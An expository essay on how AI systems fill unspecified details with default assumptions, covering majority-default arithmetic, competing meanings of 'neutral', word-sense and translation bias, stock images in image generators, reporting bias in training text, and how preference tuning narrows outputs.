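# Defaults as Bias in AI Systems: What Models Assume When Nothing Is Specified

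## How an unstated default becomes a bias

A default in an AI system is the value the system supplies for a detail that the request left open. Almost every answer contains several. When someone types "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July" into a chatbot, the system has to choose the cities, the budget, the departure airport, and the number of travellers. It also has to assume what they eat, how far they can walk in the heat, and which passports they hold, and decide whether to add a warning or ask a question. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use this request as their example in *What Prompts Don't Say*, and the sample answer goes from Beijing to Xi'an to Shanghai, a sensible route that nothing in the request called for.

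A request like this is an underspecified prompt because several different outputs would satisfy it equally well. Yang and colleagues use the term only for omissions that matter, such as whether a trip adviser should mention visas, since a traveller who isn't told about them may find out at the border. Most omissions matter less, and many are convenient. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) compares a generative model to a decompression algorithm, which expands a short description by guessing the rest. In its example, a user who wants a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree may mildly prefer an oak, but not enough to write a sentence about it. Guessing becomes a problem when the same guess recurs, goes unstated, and repeatedly disadvantages the same people.

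Linguists call a closely related pattern markedness, in which one category goes unnamed as the norm and speakers name the others as departures from it. In the 1930s Roman Jakobson and Nikolai Trubetzkoy, of the Prague School, analysed oppositions in which one member is marked and the other is not. "Lioness" can only mean a female, for example, while "lion" can mean either sex. *Marked Personas* (2023) applied the idea to language models and social groups: people assume the dominant group unless told otherwise, and label everyone else. Which group goes unlabelled depends on who is talking. *StereoTales* (2026), a multilingual study of stereotypes in language models, set a separate unmarked origin and religion for each prompt language before running its tests. If writers say "nurse" and "male nurse", a model trained on their text picks up the assumption that nurses are women, even if no sentence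 states it.

A default can come from the text a model learns from or from any later stage of development, and an outsider often has to guess which. Developers begin with a base model, which learns only to predict text. They then apply preference tuning, which trains the model further towards the answers that human or AI raters prefer and can also narrow the variety of what it produces. A company building a product adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that goes before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. The product team also designs an interface, choosing details such as how many answers it shows and which currency it uses. Yang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on requirements that the prompt did not state. The models met 70.7% of the format requirements in at least 98% of their outputs, but did so for only 22.9% of the requirements that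 apply in special circumstances, such as warning about the weather. The researchers suspect that developers trained the format habits in after the base model was finished.

Repeating an open request may not reveal what it left unspecified, because a model can fill the gap the same way each time. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this on computer code in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. One of their tasks asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. The person who wrote the task meant the largest whole number, but the models kept writing functions that return the largest number of any kind. Richter and Papadakis then took 378 short Python problems in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and drew ten programs per problem from each of three models. Depending on the model and the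 kind of gap, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the problems. The models had settled on a wrong reading in 23% to 55% of the altered problems, compared with roughly one in ten with the original wording, and nothing in the outputs distinguished these cases from those where they had settled on the intended reading. Because the gaps were artificial and the models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3) are no longer new, the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern.

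### Right on average, wrong for the same people

A competent system would settle on one reading for a simple arithmetic reason. Suppose that 80% of the people who ask for an itinerary in some city want museums and 20% want restaurants, and that the system knows these shares but nothing about the person asking. It can plan museums for everybody, match the population by planning museums in 80% of its answers and restaurants in the rest, or flip a coin each time.

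| Rule | A users who get what they meant | B users who get what they meant | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| A in 80% of answers, B in 20% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| A and B equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 68% is the sum of the A users who happen to get A (0.8 × 0.8) and the B users who happen to get B (0.2 × 0.2). More generally, if q is the share of answers that are A, the success rate is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. This rises steadily with q, so always answering A maximises the average success rate. Psychologists call the proportional rule probability matching, and people in prediction experiments often follow it even though it makes them less accurate.

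"Always A" clearly has the best average result, but it fails every B user. A B user who asks again gets museums again, whereas under the proportional rule, five attempts would produce at least one restaurant plan about two times in three. "Always A" also exaggerates the majority preference, since a population that is 80% A sees answers that are 100% A. A rule that is optimal on average can therefore be a systematic bias, even with no prejudice in the calculation. The proportional rule is not fully fair either, because it serves A users four times as often as B users. Only the coin treats the two groups equally, but it fails half the users in each.

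Real requests leave many details open, and a user's preferences about those details tend to be correlated. Park and colleagues model this with two clusters of users who have opposite preferences on a list of yes-or-no features, where each user departs from the cluster on any one feature with a fixed probability. For example, with an 80/20 split, ten features and a 10% chance of departure, a system that fills in every detail to suit the majority gets one detail wrong, on average, for a majority user and nine wrong for a minority user. In their model, this is still the best guess on average when the system has no other information. If the minority is small enough, the system does best under the same objective by not asking users what they prefer.

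*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) shows a matching result for a recommender whose only objective is its users' welfare. With no information about the user, it never recommends the minority's preferred content. With equally imprecise information about both groups, it recommends that content at most in proportion to the minority's share of the population.

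Haupt also shows that the bias can favour a minority. Suppose all B users and a quarter of A users hint at food in their requests. Each of these groups is 20% of the population, so half the people who give the hint are B users. If the system breaks that tie in favour of B users, restaurants appear in 40% of its answers, twice the B users' share of the population, and the errors affect A users. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whose wishes the system can infer well.

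All of this assumes that the system's estimate of the shares among its users is accurate, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. A language model's estimate comes largely from the shares in its training text. If B users write less than A users, "always A" might not even be right on average.

### Four things "neutral" can mean

The 80/20 case has no obviously neutral answer, partly because people use "neutral" for at least four standards. In an invented example, nine in ten nurses in a country are women, and an image generator asked for a hundred pictures of a nurse there draws ninety women and ten men.

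The batch fails if neutral means equal shares, because it should have had fifty of each, but it is perfect if neutral means shares that match the population. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) calls these standards demographic parity and proportional representation, and finds no single definition of fairness in the literature. Output that fails one standard can also fail the other. In a 2023 study that the survey cites, Naik and Nushi found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the actual US workforce figures.

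Neutral can also mean faithful to what a particular user intends. If a hospital types "a nurse" to get a picture for a leaflet recruiting men into nursing, an image of a woman doesn't suit its purpose, regardless of who appears in the model's other images of nurses. Neutral can also mean that users perceive no slant, which depends on the user. If ninety of a hundred pictured nurses are women, one viewer may see an accurate reflection of the profession and another a stereotype.

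Calling a default skewed means comparing it with a reference distribution, the mix of outputs that should have appeared, and someone has to choose that mix. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes an image system that lets users choose equal shares, regional shares or a mix of their own. Users can also ask for "demographically neutral" images, but even this setting has a default, because the system still needs a target and uses equal shares unless the user says otherwise.

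In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) give two reasons to doubt population shares, which look like the most objective of these standards. First, many social groups offer no stable reference to match, because their boundaries are disputed and their members disagree about what is accurate. Second, accurate images can do harm. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. These results were more or less accurate at the time, but in their view could still reinforce the lower standing of one group. The second reason is easier to reject than the first, because it is a moral argument about what images ought to do, and some people may want a search engine to report the world as it is.

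A system writing text can often leave out a detail that the user didn't specify, but a bias may still appear across many outputs. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) examined about 23,800 AI-written completions of animal stories and found that models frequently avoided giving the animal a gender by repeating the noun or using neutral pronouns. Any one of those stories looks neutral, but a child who read the whole collection would meet masculine animals in the starring role much more often than feminine ones.

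On political questions, an answer can do what the user intended and still seem slanted. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines an answer as neutral when opposing sides approve of it equally, which deliberately gives the smaller side more weight than its numbers would. Under the editorial standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), neutrality depends on the type of prompt. If a user explicitly asks for the case for one position, writing it is neutral and refusing is a failure. A good one-sided essay meets that standard but could still do badly with a mixed panel of readers. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar conflict between "uniform" neutrality, where everybody gets much the same answer, and "reflective" neutrality, where each user gets a system that shares their leanings. It rates uniform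 neutrality as fair but weak on user agency, and reflective neutrality as strong on user agency but weak on fairness.

### An older taxonomy and a newer definition

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. They were writing about software that booked flights and matched doctors to hospitals, but their definition still fits AI models. A default must meet both conditions to count as a bias. A model that makes every unspecified tree an oak is systematic, but it isn't biased in this sense because it treats nobody unfairly.

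They then divided bias by its source. Pre-existing bias is present in society before the system is built, like the assumption behind "male nurse". Technical bias comes from the system's constraints and design choices. "Always A" is at least partly technical bias, since the population accounts for the 80% and the rule adds the other 20 points. Emergent bias appears in use, when the actual users or their circumstances differ from what the designers had in mind. For example, a chatbot built for one country's tenants might give a tenant in another country the wrong law.

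Defaults can also shift after release, which is another way emergent bias can arise. Yang and colleagues found that when the prompt did not ask for skimmable text, the August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May 2024 version. Developers who relied on the earlier default would have seen their product change even if they had changed nothing themselves.

One default can have all three origins, which may need different repairs. More representative training data would help with a pre-existing bias, but it would not stop a rule from turning 80% into 100%.

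*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) gives a more recent definition that leaves out fairness. An "attribute hallucination" occurs when a prompt names an object without describing it and the image generator adds an attribute that the prompt never implied. For example, "a doctor" comes out as a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" as tall, tiered and white. The paper distinguishes this from getting a requested detail wrong, such as drawing a blue cake when the prompt asked for a red one. The distinction is useful because most tests of image generators check only whether the requested things appear, so they don't flag the white cake as an error.

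Taken literally, the definition is too broad. A photorealistic picture of a doctor has to show some kind of clothing, so practically every such picture contains attributes that nobody requested, even if the generator varies them freely. Kasaei and Rohban's examples avoid this problem by using words like "consistently" and "always", which make the bias a pattern across many images that a single image can't establish.

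### If some default is unavoidable

A picture of a doctor has to show somebody, so some default is unavoidable, and calling defaults biased might seem uninformative about any particular one. Fisher and colleagues defend a strong version of the premise that defaults are unavoidable in politics. They argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate position is also a position and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. The animal stories are a similar case, because leaving gender out was also a choice and had an effect.

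The premise is mostly right, though it is weaker for text, which can leave a doctor's sex unstated when a photorealistic portrait usually can't. The conclusion doesn't follow, however. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they compare imperfect options by asking, among other things, how transparent each one is and how much control it leaves the user. Defaults in general can be compared in much the same way, by who bears the errors, whether those people can see them, and how much effort it takes to override the default.

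In an example from Park and colleagues, a user asks for a picture of a flag next to the Eiffel Tower. A model will probably infer the French flag. A user who wanted the Italian flag sees the mistake at once and fixes it with a word. A programmer who wanted the largest number of a particular kind, but gets a function that returns the largest of any kind, is worse off. The code runs and the output looks plausible, so the error may surface only when something else breaks. An itinerary that never mentions a visa is worse still. It fails only travellers with certain passports, and those who most need the correction can't ask for it because they don't know anything is missing. All three systems had to handle an unspecified detail, but they arguably did not do so equally well.

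The reply runs into difficulty when these considerations conflict. "Always A" makes fewer errors than the proportional rule but distributes them less evenly. Stating every assumption would make defaults visible but answers unreadable. Choosing between such options requires deciding how much one B user's repeated failures should count against the convenience of several A users, and the arithmetic doesn't settle that. Park and colleagues make this decision an explicit setting in their model, a number for how much the designer dislikes inequality. At zero, the system caters to the likelier group. As the number rises, the best output can become a mixture of both groups' preferences that fully suits neither.

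Many cases don't need that number. An itinerary may assume that the traveller has an EU passport, for example. Stating this at the top doesn't change the guess, but it lets a traveller with a different passport catch the error before leaving for the airport.

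## Words with several meanings, and the one the model picks

*Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2022) cites estimates that 7% to 15% of English words have several unrelated meanings and that as many as 84% have several related ones. "Bat" has two unrelated meanings: an animal and a piece of sports equipment. "Market" has related meanings in "fish market" and "stock market", though only the first is a place with a smell. Each distinct meaning is called a word sense. A request that contains an ambiguous word leaves the sense open unless the rest of the wording settles it.

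People also have defaults when a word has several meanings. Trott and Bergen point to experiments in which people almost always activated the dominant sense of a word like "bat", even when the sentence supported the other one. Readers usually still reach the right meaning, so briefly activating the dominant sense doesn't mean they have misread the sentence.

### The most frequent sense

In word-sense disambiguation, a system reads a word in a sentence and picks the intended sense from a fixed list, usually the one in WordNet, a lexical database compiled by experts at Princeton. In a sentence about Sirius, it should choose the astronomical sense of "star", not the celebrity sense. When unsure, many older systems chose the word's most frequent sense. This is the "always A" rule applied to vocabulary, and it gives the best average score for the same reason.

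Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, proposed a measure of how far a system leans towards one sense. Take all the test sentences in which a word has sense i, and find the share that the system misreads as sense j. Adding these shares over all the other senses gives the bias towards j:

B(j) = Σ n(i→j) / N(i), summed over every sense i other than j

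Here n(i→j) is the number of sentences with sense i that the system reads as j, and N(i) is the total number of sentences with sense i. The word's overall sense bias is the largest of its B values. Suppose a system reads fifty sentences containing "bat", with these results:

| True sense | Sentences | Read as animal | Read as club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Club | 10 | 4 | 6 |

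The bias towards the animal is 4/10, or 0.4, and the bias towards the club is 2/40, or 0.05, so the word's sense bias is the larger of the two, 0.4. The system is right 88% of the time, even though it misreads four in ten of the clubs. A system that always answered "animal" would be right 80% of the time, but its bias would be 1, the maximum for a word with two senses.

Loureiro and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using twenty ambiguous words. They gave BERT equally many labelled examples of each sense, so any remaining bias probably came from its original training text, where some senses are far more common than others. Under the standard training method, the average bias fell from 0.232 with one example per sense to 0.021 with thirty. BERT's errors often favoured the more common sense. It labelled "Java" as the programming language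 when it meant the island, and "digit" as a numeral when it meant a finger. Some of the measured bias was noise. In three runs with one example per sense, BERT labelled the financial "bank" as a riverbank in 1%, 60% and 70% of cases.

Using equal numbers of examples for each sense also had a drawback when real usage was uneven. For "deck", it helped the larger version of BERT identify 52 percentage points more of the rare-sense cases. But the model's precision on that sense fell by 27 points, because it now also assigned the rare sense to sentences that used a different one.

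For years, the best specialised systems scored between about 79% and 83% on the standard English test, but these scores are now out of date. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested 57 language models on a corrected version of a later test. The leading models scored close to 95%, and the best scored 95.6%. Some of the remaining errors may be on items that have no right answer. On the hardest items, three professional lexicographers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

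A score of 95% does not prove that sense bias is gone. The test gives the model a list of senses to choose from, but in ordinary use it has no list showing that a "shot" can be a rocket launch. An average can also hide errors on rare senses, since few sentences use them. If rare senses made up 5% of a test, a system could misread every one and still score 95%.

The direct evidence on rare word senses predates the best current models. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) states that language models still struggle with rare senses, but the large models it used were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, none of which is close to the current frontier. *Inspicio* (2026), which concerns historical languages, describes even the strongest systems as imperfect on rare senses, but relies on studies from 2023 to 2025. It is therefore uncertain how often the best models of late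 2026 misread a rare sense, though I expect the rate has fallen along with the overall error.

In *BALANCER*, Sumanathilaka and colleagues trained four small models on large collections of sense-labelled sentences. The models improved on general tests but did worse than before the extra training on two sets of hard and rare cases. Training on ordinary text had strengthened the common meanings at the expense of the others. To correct this, the researchers look up the same number of example sentences for every candidate meaning before the model decides, so that it no longer sees more evidence for the common ones.

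All these tests supply a sentence that settles the meaning, so they count misreadings. A default appears when nothing settles the meaning. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing this, using "may" and "must". "She may leave" can grant permission or state a possibility. Of the seven models tested, the larger ones trained on general text preferred the more common sense, but only when the test sentences lacked clarifying context. A model can therefore interpret words very well in context and still have a strong default without that context.

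### Two meanings in one picture

Image generators often receive prompts with hardly any context. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, gave short ambiguous prompts to Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, and counted what appeared in thirty pictures for each:

| Prompt | One sense only | Other sense only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bat | 30 animal | 0 club | 0 | 0 |
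| a boy holds a black bat | 4 animal | 17 club | 4 | 5 |
| a crane | 24 bird | 4 machine | 2 | 0 |
| a crane surrounded by nature | 9 bird | 16 machine | 5 | 0 |
| a seal on an envelope | 25 animal | 0 wax or official seal | 2 | 3 |

A neutral prompt deliberately leaves a detail unstated. One such prompt, "a bat", produced the animal every time. Context sometimes helped, as with the boy, but not always. Mentioning an envelope should rule out the sea mammal as the meaning of "seal", yet 25 of the 30 pictures showed only the mammal. White and Cotterell chose prompts that had already given mixed or double results, so their counts don't measure how common such errors were. The generator is also now four years old.

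The result in the "both" column is stranger. Earlier in 2022, Royi Rassin, Shauli Ravfogel and Yoav Goldberg had reported that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often drew two meanings of one word in the same picture, such as a flying animal beside a baseball bat for the word "bat". They saw this less often in smaller generators.

White and Cotterell propose that the encoding of "bat", the lists of numbers into which the generator converts the word, is roughly a sum of the word's meanings. To test whether a generator can draw both parts of such a sum, they averaged the encodings of two unrelated prompts. With "dog" and "lake", 16 of 30 pictures showed both, 11 showed only a lake and 3 showed only a dog. This type of generator starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the encoding. No step requires a choice between the meanings, so both can appear in the finished picture.

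If the meanings really do add up, it should be possible to subtract one. White and Cotterell wrote sets of matching phrases, such as "a bat in a box", "a fruit bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a store", and compared the encodings of "bat" in each. This gave them an approximate direction for each sense, v₁ for the animal and v₂ for the club. To favour the club, they replaced the word's encoding v with

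v − P(v) + w

where P(v) is the part of v that lies in the plane of the two directions, and w is the part of v₂ that has nothing in common with v₁, scaled up to the full length of v₂. The words of the prompt stay the same. After the edit, "a bat" gave a club alone in 16 pictures, both senses in 8, the animal alone in 2 and neither in 4. For "a seal on an envelope", the matching edit raised the number of pictures showing only a wax or official seal from 0 to 21.

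The edit shows that the generator could produce the less common sense of a word even when that sense never appeared in its unedited output. The method is mainly useful for research, because it requires access to the model's internals and hand-written phrases for every word. Users can instead specify the sense in the prompt, for example by typing "baseball bat" when they want the club.

### When another language forces the choice

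French has one word for the animal, *chauve-souris*, and another for the club, *batte*, so a program translating "a bat" into French must normally choose one. White and Cotterell explain that the model turns its encoding into a probability for each possible next word and selects one, and the words that follow then fit that selection. A French reader who doesn't see the English can't tell that there was a choice.

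DiBiMT, a test that Niccolò Campolungo and colleagues published in 2022, measures this kind of bias in translation. According to White and Cotterell, it shows that translation systems often favour a word's more common meaning, regardless of context.

Grammatical gender forces a similar choice. "The doctor has arrived" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, but a Spanish translation normally has to use *el médico* or *la médica*. In 2019, Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues built the WinoMT test from English sentences in which a pronoun shows a person's gender, as "she" does in "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair." A translation that makes the mechanic a man is wrong. The systems they tested made such mistakes more often when the person's gender went against the stereotype for the job.

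Both tests predate the chatbots that many people now use for translation, so their original scores are weak evidence about current systems. Systems that use context better should make fewer of the errors WinoMT measures, because the sentence contains the answer. Context within the sentence can't settle how to translate "The doctor has arrived", where either gender is acceptable and a bias appears only over many sentences. Some translation tools now show both the masculine and feminine forms.

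Grammatical gender can also affect a generated picture when nobody asks for a translation. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) collected 200 nouns from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian whose grammatical gender conflicts with the gender stereotype of what they name. French *une sentinelle*, a guard, is feminine, while German *der Wildfang*, a tomboy, is masculine. They put these nouns and their English and Chinese equivalents into four prompt templates and generated 28,800 images with DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux Pro 1.1. Three other AI models then classified the people in the pictures as male, female or neither, and at least two had to agree.

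In gendered languages, masculine nouns for things that people associate with women produced men in 73% of the images that the classifiers could sort, compared with 22% for their English versions. The gap also appeared among occupations alone, so subject matter doesn't explain it.

Feminine grammar had a much smaller effect on average. Women appeared in 38% of the sorted images, compared with 28% in English according to the paper's abstract, or about 35% when its detailed results are averaged. Some individual shifts were large, but they went in both directions. French feminine nouns raised the share of women from 15% to 53% with Flux, while German ones lowered it from 53% to 25% with DALL-E 3. Saeed and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias in English may have shrunk the gap, but their data can't confirm this.

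The French templates also marked gender in the article, the adjective and the participle, with *un seul* and *engagé* in one version and *une seule* and *engagée* in the other, so the study measures the effect of a whole gendered sentence rather than the noun alone. Some translations also change the meaning. French *commérage* means gossip as talk, whereas an English "gossip" can be a person who spreads it, which might by itself put a woman in the image. These problems make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of a jump of about 50 points in the same direction for all five languages and all three generators. A French speaker who asks for a *sentinelle* did not choose the word's gender, and may get images of different people from those an English speaker gets by asking for a guard.

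### A tree without roots

A word with only one relevant sense can still leave a great deal unspecified. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) uses "tree" as an example. Nava Haghighi asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree, hoping for one with roots, and got a lone trunk with spreading branches. According to *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), published by Stanford HAI, which Landay co-directs, she then added that she was from Iran. The new tree had stereotypical Iranian patterns and stood in a desert, but still had no roots. She also tried a request in Persian, but roots appeared only when she wrote that everything in the world is connected.

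Haghighi and colleagues treat the roots as more than a matter of style. Someone who pictures a tree as a trunk and branches may overlook its exchange of water and nutrients with fungi and other trees. The researchers argue that work on bias concentrates on values, such as whether an output is fair to a group, and neglects ontology, meaning assumptions about what exists and what belongs to a thing. In their view, a system can do harm by narrowing what its users can think or talk about, even if no output insults or excludes anybody.

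They looked for such assumptions in text by asking four chatbots, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard, 14 questions. When they asked what a human is, some answers distinguished biological, cultural and philosophical definitions, but all of them started from a separate biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after they asked it to consider non-Western views. In another example of markedness, the chatbots treated Western traditions as the unlabelled norm. They listed Western schools of thought individually, usually without calling them Western, but grouped others under headings such as "Indigenous ontologies".

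Haghighi and colleagues conclude that more varied training data wouldn't be enough, because the chatbots already had some of that variety and could produce the alternatives on request, but didn't do so unprompted. That part of the argument is persuasive, and it matches what happened when White and Cotterell edited the encoding of "bat".

The claim about users' imagination has much less evidence behind it. The researchers put each question to each chatbot once, and they present the exercise as a way to raise questions, not as an audit. One picture per prompt can't establish how often roots are missing. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone thought differently after seeing a rootless tree. The default can be defended too, because roots are mostly underground and a picture of a tree normally shows what a person standing near it would see. A user who wants roots can ask for them,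 though this helps only users who have already thought of roots. It would take an experiment to find out whether a rootless picture keeps the others from thinking of them.

### Words the model doesn't know

An image generator normally has to produce a picture even when it meets an unknown word, whereas a chatbot can say that it doesn't know the word. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied what Midjourney produces from such words. They wrote 130 prompts that it was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Unrelated prompts kept returning the same few images. The researchers identified ten of these and gave them nicknames, such as "Lady-Birdhead" for a woman with a bird where a hat would be.

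These prompts all used the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. Other seeds produced different pictures, although they shared some motifs. In longer prompts, familiar words tended to determine most of the picture, so the unknown word had little visible effect.

To see whether the pattern occurred in ordinary use, the researchers collected 189,432 short prompts people posted to Midjourney's public channels between July 2022 and March 2025, along with the four images each produced, 757,728 in all. A program grouped images that looked alike. It then discarded any group in which at least half of the prompts shared a word, or in which the prompts were close in meaning, since prompts like "dog" and "labrador" should produce similar images. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, about 4.8% of the total.

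That percentage doesn't estimate how often Midjourney falls back on a stock picture, because the sample left out prompts longer than 25 characters, which are less likely to trigger one, and the result depends on the researchers' similarity thresholds. Some groups may also not come from unknown words. Midjourney's training data is secret, and vague phrases made of familiar words, such as "absolute ownership", can have the same effect. None of the ten images from the first experiment turned up in the larger collection, probably because the collection's images came from random seeds. The evidence supports recurring motifs better than a fixed set of fallback pictures.

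Users don't always notice when part of their request is lost. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people a prompt for a woman with a raven on her head, next to an image made with "raven" secretly replaced by a nonsense word. Satisfaction averaged 4.9 out of 7, slightly above the 4.6 for an image made from the unaltered prompt. When the nonsense word replaced "leaves and flowers", the score was 2.6, and an outright default image scored 2.4. Each condition used only one image, so the scores partly reflect the particular images, but the raven case suggests that people can accept an attractive image as matching a word the generator never received.

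Someone who typed a known word can recognise the failure more easily than someone who invented a name and has no fixed idea of how it should look. But a person writing in a less well-represented language may be using ordinary words. The prompts that led to overlapping sets of stock images included *bata*, *aso* and *apoy*, the Tagalog words for "child", "dog" and "fire".

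## How training turns a common answer into the standard one

A base model gets its first defaults from what people write, and how often people write about something is a poor guide to how common it is. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) used phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". The text mentioned people's eyes about 390 times as often as their spleens. Per mile travelled, American motorcycles crashed roughly 650 times as often as planes in 2006, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

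Gordon and Van Durme call this gap reporting bias. They explain part of it with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers tell listeners as much as they need to know and no more. People don't usually say "the man with two legs", because listeners already assume he has two. People also write about what interests them, so they write more about murder than about breathing.

Someone who writes "male nurse" but never "female nurse" is following Grice's principle too. A model that only counted phrases might conclude that most nurses are men. But sentences also contain what their writers take for granted. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. The pronoun in "the nurse took off her coat" similarly reflects an assumption that nurses are women. Text therefore gives a model evidence both for and against that assumption, and what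 the model learns depends partly on how much context it can use.

### Green bananas

*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) measured reporting bias with colours. Crowd workers rated how often 521 familiar objects come in each of eleven colours, providing a standard that didn't depend on text. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers also name the colour in only 5.6% of mentions of objects with one usual colour, compared with 20.3% for things like shirts and cars, which come in many. The small language models of the time, such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa, matched the distorted counts more closely than the human ratings.

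Larger models did better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models for the typical colour of the same objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). Choosing the colour the books mention most often is right for 36.3% of the objects, and the small models scored about the same. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 64.9% when the prompt included five worked examples and 42.6% with none. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its answers matched human ratings more closely and the book counts slightly less closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may draw on longer passages, or may have learned that a word like "most" signals the usual case. Current models are far larger and better trained, so they probably get the banana's colour right.

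Increasing size helped less with some models that connect pictures with text. People who caption a photograph seldom mention where things are, how many there are or what is missing. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images, express a spatial relation that the picture shows. Models that learned to match those images with their captions scored 26% to 31% on questions about position, where guessing gives 25%, and larger versions did no better than small ones. Some commercial systems from 2024 answered nearly all the position questions correctly, but the best score on negation was 65%.

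When Kamath and colleagues asked caption writers for the missing kinds of information, the share of captions with a genuine negation rose from 2% to 52%, which shows that the omission is a habit people can drop. Reporting bias may also help explain why image generators give "a doctor" a white coat. Caption writers have little reason to mention the coat, so the word "doctor" appears by itself next to pictures that contain one. Kamath and colleagues didn't test image generators, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

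### One habit out of many

A base model often has no single default, because different wordings of a request resemble different kinds of text. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) had models make random choices, such as picking a digit from 0 to 9. They introduced each choice in 100 ways, from a playful drum roll to a formal calculation, and collected 2,000 answers for each. The base model chose 7 most often with one wording and 1 most often with another.

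Developers usually follow base training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. After this stage, all 100 wordings produced almost the same mix of digits, which closely matched a mix the base model had already produced for one wording. Preference tuning and further training then shifted more probability onto the leading options. Samanta and colleagues found this pattern in two openly released model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, on nearly all of their 15 tasks. The exception was a task with 500 possible answers, where the last stages didn't concentrate the probability as expected.

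Fine-tuning can therefore take the base model's common answer to one way of asking and make it the standard answer to every way of asking, even if it wasn't the base model's most common answer overall.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

In preference tuning, developers turn raters' judgements into a reward, a score for how good an answer is, and adjust the model to produce high-scoring answers without changing it too much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these judgements contain a typicality bias, meaning that raters prefer familiar text even when the alternatives are equally correct. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and that text seems truer when it is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues show how a preference for familiar text could cause mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few answers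 when many would be acceptable.

Let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives the answer y to some request. Suppose the reward is the answer's true quality, u(y), plus a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = u(y) + α log p₀(y)

The number α measures the strength of the typicality bias. At zero, raters respond only to quality. Tuning looks for new probabilities p(y) that make the following sum as large as possible:

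Σ p(y) × [r(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y))]

The first part is the average reward. The second is a penalty for departing from the base model, and β sets its strength. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, which means that the expression in square brackets has the same value for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

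where ∝ means "proportional to". Putting the first formula into this one turns the typicality bonus into an exponent:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If two answers are equally good, the quality term cancels, and tuning raises the odds between them to the power γ. If the base model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, the odds are 1.5. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.5, γ is 2.14, so the odds after tuning are 1.5^2.14, or about 2.4, which is roughly a 70/30 split. The table also includes the 80/20 split from the museum example.

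| β | γ | A 60/40 split becomes | An 80/20 split becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 65/35 | 90/10 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 70/30 | 95/5 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 94/6 | over 99.9% A |

These values of β are illustrative, and the formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. In the formula, the three rules for choosing between museums and restaurants differ only in the exponent. An exponent of 0 gives the coin flip, 1 gives the proportional rule, and a very large exponent gives "always A".

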